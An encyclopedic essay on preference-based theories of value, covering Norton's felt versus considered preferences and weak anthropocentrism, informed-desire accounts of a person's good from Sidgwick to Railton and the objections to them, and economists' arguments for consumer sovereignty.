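# Felt and considered preferences as a basis for value

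## What felt, considered and stated preferences are

Many philosophers and economists explain value by what people prefer. In the simplest version, an outcome is good for a person to the extent that it gives them what they want, and a public decision is good to the extent that it does this for everyone it affects. But people want things in haste, on bad information, or against their own better judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), few people defend the view that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, though a number of authors defend refined versions of it. One refinement counts the preferences a person would hold after careful thought. The American philosopher Bryan Norton developed it for environmental ethics in *Environmental ethics and weak anthropocentrism* (1984), where he separated "felt" from "considered" preferences.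 These are two of several kinds of preference that are easy to confuse, because one person can hold several kinds about the same thing at about the same time.

### What a preference is

A preference is someone's comparative evaluation of two things. Its standard form is "A prefers X to Y", where A may be a person or a group. It differs from a belief about matters of fact because it is an evaluation, from the claim that X is simply better than Y because it belongs to someone, and from wanting X because it compares X with something else.

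Suppose a walker finds a rare orchid on a hillside and wants to pick it. Strictly speaking, this is a want. It becomes a preference once she has an alternative in view, as when she prefers taking the flower home to leaving it where it grows. Norton uses the term loosely by this standard, because he defines preferences in terms of desires and needs, without a comparison. This does little harm as long as one can name the alternative.

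What exactly the walker is comparing matters more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. People evaluate what they expect to get from things. When the walker recalls that the hillside has only a handful of these orchids, and that a picked flower sets no seed, picking one is no longer the option she wanted a minute ago. Some preferences change in this way, because the person learns what an option involves while still caring about the same things. In other cases she comes to care about something new. Both can happen within ten minutes, and an onlooker would have trouble telling them apart.

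### One walker, several preferences

The walker sits down by the path, thinks it over, and concludes that she would rather leave the orchid alone. Her earlier preference for picking it and her later preference for leaving it are both *actual* preferences, meaning that she really had them at the time, whether or not she examined them or told anyone. She may well still feel the urge to pick the orchid even though she prefers, all things considered, to leave it. She may also wish that she were not the kind of person who wants to pick rare flowers. That wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or to act on.

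On the way down she meets a warden, who asks what visitors would like done with the hillside, and she tells him that nobody should pick anything. This is a *stated* preference, one that a person reports in words, for instance in a survey, a vote or a public hearing. Her statement is sincere, but she could have said the same thing out of politeness even if she had picked the orchid.

An observer who finds the orchid still standing may infer that the walker preferred to leave it. A preference inferred from a choice is called a *revealed* preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preferences by choices, without any reference to states of mind, but economists have largely not followed him. Norton (1994) points out in *Economists' Preferences and the Preferences of Economists* that people's choices depend on their opportunities as well as their preferences,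 so nobody can observe preferences directly. If there had been a fence around the orchid, the walker would have left it there while wanting it just as much.

Economists also distinguish preferences from passing wants. Norton uses an economics textbook's definition, which says that a person's preferences consist of all the hypothetical exchanges they would make at various terms of trade. As he reconstructs the reasoning, people have many momentary and conflicting wishes, and what they would give up for a thing shows how committed they are to it. On this account, the walker's impulse counts for as much as she would pay to act on it. Economists do not question the resulting preferences, a principle they call consumer sovereignty.

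An *idealised* preference is one that a person would have under improved conditions. Any claim about such a preference depends on an *idealisation procedure*, the specified change that turns a person's actual preferences into idealised ones, such as adding information or removing inconsistency. The standard example of why inconsistency is a problem is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She walks into a shop with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays to exchange C for B, and pays again to exchange B for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and thirty cents less. A procedure that removes inconsistency has to change at least one of her three preferences, but the preferences themselves don't determine which.

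So an idealisation procedure need not have a single result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about gaps, where a person has no settled ranking of two options. Sometimes she has not thought about the comparison, and a little reflection or observation would uncover a ranking she already had. Sometimes she could fill the gap in several ways, and it is not settled which she would arrive at. Other gaps cannot be filled. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The walker's case looks easy because thinking tips her in one direction, but it is harder to say whether thinking uncovered a preference or produced one.

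### Norton's definitions

Norton (2019), in *Ética ambiental y antropocentrismo débil*, the Spanish translation of his 1984 paper, defines a *felt preference* as any desire or need of a person that some specific experience of theirs can satisfy, at least for a time. A *considered preference* is any desire or need that a person would express after careful deliberation, including a judgment that it is consistent with a rationally adopted world view. Such a *world view* includes well-founded scientific theories, a metaphysical framework that interprets them, and a set of rationally held moral and aesthetic ideals.

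To have a considered preference, a person would have to accept an entire world view on rational grounds and then alter her felt preferences until they fit it. Norton grants that nobody has ever completed this process, so considered preferences are hypothetical. They are what someone would want if she had completed it. The walker does not have a considered preference, because she has only checked a single want against a few facts and perhaps one ideal.

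Norton still thinks the idea of a considered preference is useful, because one can often show that a felt preference conflicts with part of a world view that deserves rational support without having worked out the whole world view. If picking the orchid conflicts with what the walker accepts about small plant populations and how people should treat wild places, that is enough to call her desire to pick it into question, though it doesn't establish what her considered preference would be.

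A felt preference can last for years. Afeissa (2008), in *The Transformative value of Ecological Pragmatism*, calls felt preferences spontaneous and contrasts them with preferences mediated by a vision of the world, but Norton's definition doesn't include that condition. Under his definition, a man who has wanted a cabin by a lake for thirty years has a felt preference, provided that some specific experience would satisfy it.

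### Criticising destructive wants

Norton wanted a way to criticise wants that damage the natural world without claiming that nature has value independent of people. The debate he entered centred on anthropocentrism, the thesis that "only humans are the locus of intrinsic value", as Norton puts it in a formulation quoted in Rolston's *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*. Philosophers on both sides tended to assume that a distinctively environmental ethic had to reject this thesis. Rejecting it meant defending the claim that orchids matter in their own right, which Norton considered hard to justify, but accepting it seemed to imply that an orchid is worth whatever people want it for.

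Norton (2007), in *L'éthique environnementale et l'anthropocentrisme faible*, the French translation of the paper, blames the impasse on how little attention philosophers had given to defining a human interest. If interests are nothing more than felt preferences, they cannot be criticized. Decision-makers then ask people what they want, perhaps correct for intensity, work out which wants each option would satisfy, and choose the option that ranks highest. Economists like this method, Norton says, because it avoids value judgments. But if people have strongly consumerist values, their interests dictate exploiting nature, and the theory gives no grounds for objecting.

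He therefore distinguished two forms of anthropocentrism. A theory of value is *strongly anthropocentric* if it explains every value it recognises by the satisfaction of individual people's felt preferences. It is *weakly anthropocentric* if it explains every value it recognises either in that way or by the ideals that make up a world view essential to determining considered preferences.

Norton's weak definition allows value to come from felt preferences or from ideals. Afeissa drops the "or" and ties all value on the weak theory to the influence of felt preferences on ideals. The source that Norton adds is the ideals themselves, not the considered preferences that people would form in light of them. He writes that if ideals were only further preferences waiting for satisfaction, weak anthropocentrism would collapse into the strong kind.

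The practical difference shows in a thought experiment from the period, in which the last living human, who is about to die, considers wiping out another species for no reason. A strong anthropocentrist has little to say against this, since no human will be left with a frustrated want. But if people had adopted an ideal of living in harmony with nature, on religious grounds or as part of a defensible world view, that ideal would forbid the destruction even then. Norton's real examples are Hindus and Jains who refuse to kill insects out of concern for their own spiritual development, and Henry David Thoreau, who held that people can learn spiritual values from nature.

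Tom Regan, who defended the inherent value of natural things, had already objected that an ideal of this kind assumes the value it claims to do without, because anyone who holds that there is a right way to treat a thing grants that the thing has value. Norton answered with the example of his neighbour's horse. There is a right way to treat the horse because the neighbour matters and does not want it hurt, and accepting this commits nobody to the intrinsic value of horses. The example refutes Regan's general principle. But it depends on the neighbour's preferences, so it cannot show that an ideal alone can protect something. For that, Norton relies on the Jains and Thoreau.

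Later statements of Norton's view are less demanding and less precise than his 1984 definitions. Norton (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, describes weak anthropocentrists as people who base policy on the full range of human values, not just economic ones. He includes his own love of wolves, though he assigns wolves no value independent of humans. Minteer (2009), in *Unity among Environmentalists?*, gives a similarly broad account, which includes what Norton called transformative value, the capacity of an experience such as paddling through a swamp to turn felt preferences into more considered ones. The rationally adopted world view plays little part in either version.

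### Two contrasts inside one distinction

The terms "felt" and "considered" combine two distinctions. One is between spur-of-the-moment preferences and preferences that come out of reflection. The other is between preferences a person actually has and preferences they would have if things were different. Norton's standard examples differ in both respects: a felt preference is usually an unreflective want that a person really has, and a considered preference is a reflective one that nobody has yet. People can also actually hold reflective preferences, though these examples make it easy to assume that such preferences are always hypothetical. The orchid case includes an example of every combination.

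| | Momentary | Reflective |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual** | She sees the orchid and wants to pick it. | After ten minutes' thought she prefers to leave it. |
| **Hypothetical** | She would have wanted a second orchid round the bend, had she seen it. | She would prefer something or other about the orchid if she held a complete, rationally adopted world view. |

The preference she reaches by the path is reflective and actual, and Norton has no good term for it. It is not a considered preference, because she has not worked out a world view. It may not be a felt preference either, because Norton's definition requires that some experience of hers could satisfy it. If she now wants the orchid to go on growing after she has left, no experience of hers could satisfy that want.

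Keeping the contrasts apart also shows how far an objection applies. Someone may doubt that anybody can know what the walker would prefer under a perfected world view, but that doubt doesn't affect the preference she formed beside the path, which she can report and act on today. Similarly, the complaint that people want things thoughtlessly is a reason to value reflection, but not by itself a reason to replace their actual preferences with hypothetical ones.

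### Which preferences, and whose

The walker example raises only the question of which of a person's preferences count. Another question is which beings have preferences that count at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* lists this among the open problems for preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies preferences overall. Someone has to decide which entities count as agents, how to weigh them, and how strong their preferences are.

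Norton's definitions mention only human individuals, but this restriction can be dropped without changing the rest. If a deer on the hillside wants to eat the orchid, one could remove the word "human" from Norton's account of felt preference and count the deer's appetite alongside the walker's first impulse. The resulting theory would rely on felt preferences alone and would not be anthropocentric. Two people who agree that only humans count can also disagree about whether to go by the walker's impulse or her second thoughts. People not yet born are a further case because they neither choose nor state anything, and Norton, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, argues that present decisions determine which of them will ever exist.

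An answer to one question can still affect the other. If only preferences that would survive deliberation count, the deer's preferences seem not to count, and perhaps small children's don't either. But that follows only if a being must be able to do the deliberating itself. One could ask instead what the deer would go for if it knew which plants were poisonous. A being can also have a preference without being able to state it, as the deer does if it walks past the grass to get to the orchid.

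## The case for relying on considered preferences

### Testing a want against a world view

A man might sincerely want a cabin by a lake for thirty years without anyone having talked him into it. Defenders of considered preferences hold that this is not enough to make it good to satisfy his want, because a sincere, lasting want can still be a poor one. Norton argues for this by comparing the want with a world view.

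To examine a man's wish to build a cabin on a lakeshore, one first asks what would satisfy him, since he may want quiet, fishing or a good investment. One then looks for the parts of a defensible world view that bear on building there. These might include the ecological fact that septic tanks and cleared shorelines feed algae in small lakes. One interprets such facts through a metaphysical framework, for example one that treats people as part of the same natural system as the fish. An ideal of living in harmony with other species gives the man a reason to care about the algae. Finally, one asks whether someone could accept all of this and still want that cabin on that shore.

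Suppose nobody could do so consistently. The man may still want the cabin as badly as ever, but because the want has failed the test, he and other people have a reason to criticise it. In a passage of the 1984 paper that Afeissa quotes, Norton writes of the "criticism and replacement of felt values with more rational ones". The replacement can be modest. If the man wants quiet, a cabin half a mile back in the woods might do just as well. Because Norton requires ideals to have rational support too, a clash between a want and an ideal could in principle count against the ideal.

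Norton states the argument conditionally. To the extent that environmentalists can make a case for a world view that stresses how closely humans are related to other species, they can also make a case for ideals of harmony with nature, and use those ideals to criticise wants that are merely exploitative. The criticism is only as strong as the case for the world view. The man can reject the criticism by rejecting the ideal, but then he has to argue about the ideal, whereas there would be nothing to argue about if felt preferences were the only basis for value.

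### Demand value and transformative value

People also change what they want without anyone arguing with them. In *Why Preserve Natural Variety?*, Norton (1986) distinguished two ways a thing can be valuable to people. It has *demand value* if it can satisfy a preference someone already has, and *transformative value* if encountering it can lead someone to examine or change a preference. Suppose a teenager who listens only to pop music receives a ticket to a symphony concert. Its demand value to her is roughly what she could sell it for. If she goes and comes home wanting to hear more, the concert has changed what satisfies her, and the price she would have accepted for the ticket that morning doesn't reflect that change.

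Norton applied the distinction to wild species. People who wanted to preserve species had usually argued either that the species met some narrow human need or that they had intrinsic value, a controversial idea that few people understood well. Transformative value gave them another argument. A hillside of orchids has value to a walker who wants one for a vase, but it has transformative value if walking there makes her less interested in putting flowers in vases. Minteer classifies this value as instrumental but noneconomic, since people use nature to criticise their own desires, while Afeissa thinks it is neither instrumental nor intrinsic. Minteer's reading fits weak anthropocentrism more easily, because on that reading the benefit still goes to people.

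The distinction also challenges an assumption in economics. *The evolution of preferences* (Norton, Costanza and Bishop 1998) describes the conventional approach as one in which tastes come from outside the economic system and the economic problem is how best to satisfy them. An analyst who works this way can count what people would pay for the hillside today, but she cannot account for how closing it would affect what the next generation of walkers want.

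However, casinos transform preferences too. Someone who goes once for the free dinner may come home wanting to gamble, and few people would count this in the casino's favour. So transformative value needs a standard for telling improvements from other changes, and in Norton's theory that standard has to come from the world view. To show that the woods have transformative value in his sense, one would have to show that time there changes what people want and also defend the ideals by which the later wants are judged better.

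### Informed desire as a definition of a person's good

Norton's test can show that a want is a poor one, but it doesn't define what is good for the person who has it, as theories of welfare try to do. Preferentialists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, hold that only the satisfaction of individual preferences has intrinsic value, so they have to say which preferences count. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of why these can't simply be the preferences people have. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the marriage would not benefit her because, unknown to her, they are incompatible and it would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple doesn't want it, but could benefit from it because he would love it.

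One could respond by giving up on preferences and saying that good marriages and pleasant tastes are good for people whether or not they want them. According to Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, this risks alienation, because if a person's good had no connection with her motivations, it would be hard to explain why she should take an interest in it. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* similarly holds that the standards for judging how well someone's life goes should not be completely alien to her own ends. Informed-desire theories are meant to keep this connection while discounting desires based on mistakes.

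Henry Sidgwick gave an early version of this view in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. In the form used by later writers, X is good for A on the whole if and only if A would now desire X, all things considered, if A accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course of action open to A. This is an analysis of what it means to call something a person's good, but Sidgwick also had a view about what makes a life go well. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, counts him with Jeremy Bentham and the Mills as a hedonist about welfare, meaning that he thought a life goes well if and only if the person living it finds it agreeable.

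Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, replaced the single act of foresight with a process that, according to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Without being told what is worth wanting, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every item of information that would affect particular desires of his, drawing on the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. For Brandt, X is good for A if and only if A would desire X after cognitive psychotherapy. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare express the same idea by calling a desire rational if it would survive exposure to all the relevant available information.

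The economist John Harsanyi made a similar proposal for welfare economics. In 1977 he distinguished a person's "manifest" preferences, as shown in behaviour, from the "true" preferences the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he calls these actual and informed preferences, and describes an actual preference as "mistaken" if it disagrees with the informed one. His condition is comparative because he is interested in rankings: X is better for A than Y if and only if A would prefer X to Y given all relevant information and full use of it. He thinks economists should define people's utility functions by their informed preferences when the subject is welfare or ethics. He accepts the drawback that informed preferences are theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe.

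These definitions share a weakness. A woman who struggles with arithmetic might, if she knew everything, enjoy working on an unsolved problem in number theory more than anything else. If her good is whatever she would desire when fully informed, then working on that problem is good for her as she is now, which is absurd.

Peter Railton avoids this result in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has full knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. In Railton's example, A+ presumably has no desire for more information, because he already has all of it, but he might well want A to seek some. Similarly,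 the woman's informed self can see that the number theory problem would only frustrate her, and will advise something else.

Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Clear liquids would soon help, even with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus is a version of Lonnie who knows all this, as well as how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and whether he could get used to them. Weighing these facts, Lonnie-Plus might want to drink clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton says that Lonnie therefore has an *objective interest* in clear liquids. He holds that X is good for A, in the non-moral sense, if and only if X would serve an objective interest of A. A person's good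 is thus roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

On Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus's wants respond to these facts and do not make the liquids good for him. Railton calls these facts the *reduction basis* of the interest and compares them to the physical facts behind radioactive decay. If a physicist who knew everything relevant would assign a probability of one fifth to some event, that is because the laws of physics give it that probability.

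Railton acknowledges one gap in the advice model, which is that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires when he imagines being A. He treats this as a measurement problem like the one in ordinary surveys, where asking people about their preferences can change their answers. The comparison seems fair up to a point, but A+ no longer has any of A's limitations, so he may face a worse version of the problem than an ordinary survey respondent does. Much of the later criticism starts from this possibility.

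Railton and Norton would also disagree about some cases. Railton's A+ has facts and reasoning but no added ideals, so a fully informed collector may still want the orchid, and picking it may then be good for her. Railton accepts this result. He allows that some people, because of their makeup, may need unappealing things to flourish, and he would rather call such things morally or aesthetically bad than deny that they benefit anyone. Norton tests desires against a world view that contains moral and aesthetic ideals from the start, so the collector's desire itself can fail. His account is more useful to an environmentalist who wants to show that the collector has the wrong desire, while Railton's is more useful to a psychologist who wants to find out what is good for her without first settling which ideals are right.

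### Errors that idealisation should correct

The case for relying on considered preferences is easiest to make when a preference rests on a false belief. Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B when only medicine A would work. Ron prefers B only because he has the medical facts wrong, and his underlying aim is to get well whichever medicine he prefers. Hardly anyone would say that giving him B serves his preferences in any sense that matters, and even people who are suspicious of idealisation tend to accept this case.

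In *The Rational Criticism of Preferences* (1998), Brandt argues that facts can also bear on basic preferences, the ones that don't depend on a further aim. He bases this on the claim that people acquire such preferences through conditioning, coming to want a type of event more when they have experienced it together with something pleasant. This conditioning can go wrong. A person may have generalised from an abnormal case, overlooked unpleasant facts about the thing, taken over a teacher's suggestion, or been in an unusual mood at the time. Harsanyi gives an example of faulty generalisation, in which someone dislikes a stranger whose accent resembles that of a bad teacher from years before. Recognising where the dislike came from might weaken it.

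For Brandt, a preference counts as rationally criticised only if reflection on its defects actually changes it. If a man fully understands why he dislikes a stranger and still dislikes him, his preference passes Brandt's test. This condition makes Brandt's method value-free, but it also means that a preference with a bad history can survive.

Weakness of will is a different sort of error because the person may already know everything relevant. Harsanyi's example is a drug addict who has thought carefully about his habit and decided he would be better off without it, but gives in whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi treats the man's considered judgement as his real preference, particularly if he shows that he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help. Harsanyi would also have accepted the opposite conclusion if the man had reached it through careful reflection. He also mentions Sigmund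 Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not being able to think clearly. Most patients would choose otherwise, and in Harsanyi's view both choices can be right for the people who make them.

To handle cases of compulsion, Harsanyi requires preferences to be genuine as well as informed. This excludes the compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again, and the preference of someone who has convinced himself that he likes whatever is fashionable. These verdicts are plausible, but Harsanyi reaches them by appealing to what these people prefer "at a deeper level", and he gives no rule for finding that level. The addict's considered judgement is at least some guide, but a hand-washer who insists that he is only being careful offers no such judgement.

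Inconsistency is harder to correct, as the stamp collector who pays to trade in a circle showed. If she has misjudged one of the stamps, full information might settle which of her preferences she should drop. If she hasn't, Railton would accept the tie. He expects that A+ may sometimes find several sets of wants equally appealing, and he says that this makes the good for A plural but not problematic. That answer is reasonable for stamps, but it gives less help to an official who has one piece of land and two equally good informed rankings of its possible uses.

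The hardest cases are *adaptive preferences*, wants that people have scaled down to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the standard treatment, models them on the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that if badly deprived people learn to want little, satisfying their wants is poor evidence that they are doing well. For example, a woman whose family kept her out of school might sincerely say that she has no wish to read. She may have no false beliefs about reading, and she is not weak-willed or inconsistent.

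Brandt's procedure would have her vividly picture what reading makes possible, and perhaps recognise that her indifference began with other people's suggestions. If she then wanted to read, the case would be solved, but if she didn't, Brandt would have to call her preference rational. Railton's account does somewhat better, because its reduction basis includes her capacity to acquire new tastes as well as her present wants. If six months of lessons would leave her delighted, her informed self would know this and could recommend them. But her informed self is still a version of her, so if deprivation has shaped what she cares about most deeply, such as being useful to her family and asking for nothing, her informed self may care about the same things and advise her accordingly.

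Norton's test goes further, because a world view can contain an ideal of equal education that her preference may conflict with. If she accepts the ideal, the criticism comes from something she holds. If she doesn't, the ideal seems to come from outside, and the theory loses the connection with her own motivation that made informed desire attractive.

Some adaptation is also harmless or even admirable. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has fitted her wants to her circumstances, but no one would treat her love of teaching as an error to correct. She seems to differ from the woman who doesn't read partly in how the change came about and partly in how good her remaining options were. Information alone doesn't give us a standard for judging either of these.

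### The objection that no one could be fully informed

Ron's doctor has to know only one thing that Ron doesn't. But in a theory like Railton's, an adviser who judges what is good for a person on the whole has to be able to compare all the lives open to that person. In the mid-1990s, several philosophers argued that no such adviser could exist.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) concludes that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by Gwern on the forum LessWrong, explains Sobel's argument. Consequentialists usually judge how good each life is for the person living it and then combine the judgements in some fair way. Critics have mostly attacked the combining, but Sobel thinks judging a single life is at least as doubtful. Some experiences can't be fully known from descriptions. If this is true of the taste of pineapple, it is more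 plausibly true of what it is like to raise a child or live as a monk. So the adviser would have to live the lives he compares, or come close to it.

If the adviser lives A's possible lives one after another and remembers each, he can't learn what all of them are like, because a monk who remembers thirty years as a banker does not have the experience of a monk who has never known anything else. If the adviser instead forgets each life before the next begins and recovers all the memories at the end, he has lived each life as it would be, but the banker and the monk may have reached opposite verdicts on both lives. He then has to decide between them from some further point of view, and it isn't clear why that one should have authority over the others. Sobel also raises the possibility that a mind with so much knowledge would go mad, or would find A's ordinary existence so diminished that it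 wished A dead.

Rosati (1995) reaches a similar conclusion in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* by considering what it takes to appreciate a life. A devout person can see what is good in a religious life that a sceptic may see only as a waste. To appreciate all her possible lives from a single standpoint, a person would need the traits and sensibilities of everyone she might become, and some of these exclude others. Rosati also mentions Allan Gibbard's defence of an older view, on which comparing one person's possible experiences raises the same problem as comparing the experiences of different people. If that view is right, the lives are no easier to compare when they all belong to the same person.

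Rosati also questions the informed adviser's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she thinks that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, and that an adviser with enough insight to survey everything may need capacities the person lacks. A timid man may have no reason to listen to a self who got rid of his timidity in order to advise him. Zhuang (2025) gives a variation in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. David is miserable abroad and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. If his informed self recommends the festival because David already loves music, then David's good depends on his present state of mind more than Railton wants. If the informed self learned to love music only while becoming informed, it's unclear why that love should matter to David, who feels nothing for music. And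 if an outsider can't tell what the informed self would recommend, Zhuang suspects that the account ends up explaining David's good by David's own view of it.

The last part of this argument is the weakest, because there can be a fact about what would benefit David even if no one else can discover it. The case of the newly acquired love is harder to answer. Railton can say that what matters is how David himself would respond to the festival if he went. This reply works if David would enjoy it at once, but not if he would first have to become someone else.

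Velleman's objection to Brandt applies even to a much smaller body of information. Facts can reach a person in different forms, and the form affects what the person wants. Someone who learns the risks of smoking from a statistic, from a photograph of a diseased lung and from a friend's account of his father's death has learned much the same thing three times, but may respond differently each time. Telling the person to picture the facts "vividly" doesn't specify which form to use. So there may be no single answer to what someone would desire after cognitive psychotherapy.

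Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but puts more weight on human psychology. Gathering the information would take many lifetimes, and the judgement might change as more came in. Brandt could avoid an endless search by limiting the information to the science of the day. Loeb replies that a person's good would then depend implausibly on when she lives, so that a medieval patient's good would depend on medieval medicine.

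### Replies, and how far they succeed

One reply is that the critics demand too much precision. In the discussion of Gwern's summary, a commenter compares two people who each live for a day. Alice spends it reading a good book, and Bob spends it under attack from angry baboons. Alice clearly has the better day, the commenter argues, so people can judge at least some lives. Another commenter replies that a claim like Sobel's need not rule out every comparison, just as a proof that no general method solves a class of problems doesn't show that each problem is insoluble. Both have a point, since Sobel's argument challenges the claim that the informed self would rank every life but still allows the easy comparisons.

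A defender can give up that claim. A good definition of baldness leaves borderline heads undecided. Similarly, if some fully informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, then perhaps neither life is better for her. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 master's thesis that Gwern discusses, describes how a ranking might work. The adviser compares lives two at a time, and a points system resolves ties and circular rankings. The result should be accurate without being perfectly precise. He notes that people already manage such comparisons, and that even ice-cream flavours are hard to rank exactly. This reply works if few cases are undecided. But if Rosati is right that appreciating different lives takes different people, then choices between careers or faiths, or about whether to have children, may all be undecided, and people consult theories of the good about these choices.

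Gwern also tries to turn the objection against itself. If we treat lives as computer programs, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide every non-trivial question about how they behave, and "is this life good?" looks like such a question. But this would be an equal problem for every moral theory, so Gwern concludes that we shouldn't require an infallible judge. That is right, but it doesn't address the worry that the adviser's point of view makes no sense, because a judge can be fallible only if there is a standpoint from which to judge.

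Another reply denies that the adviser has to live the lives. Anton Tupa argues in his 2006 doctoral thesis, which Gwern also describes, that factual knowledge about a life is enough to assess it, because knowing what an experience is like is not evaluative in any important sense. Everyday cases support him, such as a mother who hates pineapple but can know that her son would love it. Beaulieu gives Rosati a similar answer in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997). Gwern reports his view that a person with enough memory can appreciate points of view she no longer holds. Beaulieu also thinks that Rosati defines a person's motivation too narrowly. The timid man may have an ideal of courage, and if that ideal is part of what moves him, the informed self can appeal to it without being a stranger to him.

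These replies weaken the demand for first-hand experience, and Beaulieu's seems largely to answer the charge that the adviser has no authority. They help less with comparing different lives. The mother who knows that her son would love pineapple does not have to decide whether the monk's contentment is worth more than the banker's excitement, which the two men would judge by different standards. Even if she knew how much each would like his own life, she would have no common scale for comparing them.

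Railton's more radical option is to do without the adviser. On his theory, the facts about A make things good for A, and A+ is a device for picking those facts out. He observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires. With a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, plus the facts about A, one could work out A's objective interests without mentioning an imaginary person. The incoherence of a fully informed human being would then matter much less. But nobody has such a theory, and Railton himself acknowledges that this line of thought rests on big assumptions. Until someone supplies the theory, this reply shows only that the definition need not be incoherent, not what it implies.

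It may be better to require less information. Murphy (1999) prefers a simple theory without any idealisation, but notes that Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are directed at a *full* information condition and might not apply to a more modest one. The obvious candidate is to require only the information relevant to the choice at hand. Ron needs to know which drug treats his pneumonia, but not what it is like to be a monk. However, it is hard to decide what is relevant. A fact is relevant if learning it would change what the person wants, so one would need to check every fact to be sure that none had been missed. Partial information can also mislead. The man by the lake might give up his cabin after learning about septic tanks, want it again after hearing of a composting toilet, and then learn that the access road would do more harm than either.

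Local correction works within this limit. One starts from a particular want, identifies an error behind it, and asks how the want would change without that error. Railton points out that people are often confident about the answer. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Norton's test works in the same way and doesn't require a finished world view. Neither Sobel's objection nor Rosati's applies here, because nobody has to survey a whole life, let alone all of them. Velleman's might still apply, but it is weaker when every reasonable way of presenting the facts changes the want in the same way.

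Railton hoped that local corrections would also lead back to the full theory, since a series of small changes in belief could add up to a large one and so allow extrapolation all the way to A+. This gives one answer only if the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". There is reason to doubt it, because someone who learns to love the quiet of the lake before hearing what lakeside land is worth may end up wanting something different from someone who hears the price first, even though both finish with the same facts.

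Local correction gives defenders of considered preferences much of what they need, but not a definition of what is good for someone. It can show that a particular want is mistaken and often what should replace it, as with Lonnie and Ron. A definition of the form "X is good for A if and only if" must hold for every X, including lives that would change A's standards. If Lonnie recovers and wonders whether to go home or stay abroad for good, there may be no error to correct. He could know everything a sensible person would ask about both countries and still find that, whichever he chose, he would become someone who was glad of the choice.

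## The case for relying on the preferences people actually have

When Lonnie wonders whether to stay abroad, he may be making no mistake that anyone could correct, and the obvious course is to let him do what he wants. Defenders of actual preferences would say the same about many wants that people might give up if they were better informed. Economists have long relied on actual preferences, under the principle of consumer sovereignty, but Norton complained in 1994 that they hardly ever discussed why. He examined five arguments for the principle, which he gathered from economists' writings and by asking economists he knew.

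### Five arguments for consumer sovereignty

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that "what the individual wants is presumed to be good for that individual", a formulation Norton takes from the economist Alan Randall. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who thought that people are the best judges of their own well-being. John Stuart Mill disagreed, because he thought some satisfactions, such as those of a life of the mind, were better in kind than others. The principle looks easy to refute as an empirical claim, since nearly everyone has badly wanted something that turned out to be a disaster. Norton suspects that economists mean something else by it, and that what they mean depends on why they accept it.

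The argument Norton finds hardest to fault appeals to a division of labour. Economists are good at combining many people's preferences into a measure of social welfare, while psychologists and sociologists are better equipped to study how people come to have those preferences. So economists should take preferences as given and leave their origins to others. Norton grants that this makes practical sense but finds it somewhat circular. Economists explain changes in what people buy by changes in their opportunities, which works only if preferences stay the same in the meantime. That economists' models require this assumption does not show that it is good for people to get what they want.

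A closely related argument is that economists explain how preferences cause behaviour, so they have to start from some set of preferences. Norton again replies that this is a decision about where one discipline ends and another begins, and that nothing about human motives follows from it.

Some economists accept consumer sovereignty because they think scientists should make no value judgements in their work, and ranking some preferences above others, as Mill did, is a value judgement. Norton replies that deciding what to count in an analysis can itself involve values. He adds that this argument, if sound, would stop every science from evaluating preferences, not only economics. He doubts that conclusion because medicine is a science and openly aims at health.

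In conversation, economists usually gave Norton a different reason for relying on people's actual preferences. One friend asked who should decide what is best for people if they don't decide for themselves. Norton calls this the democracy argument. He answers that doubting whether satisfying an addict's preferences makes the addict better off doesn't require abandoning democracy or favouring totalitarianism. He adds that economists can't combine this argument with the one about value neutrality, since a commitment to self-determination is a value judgement.

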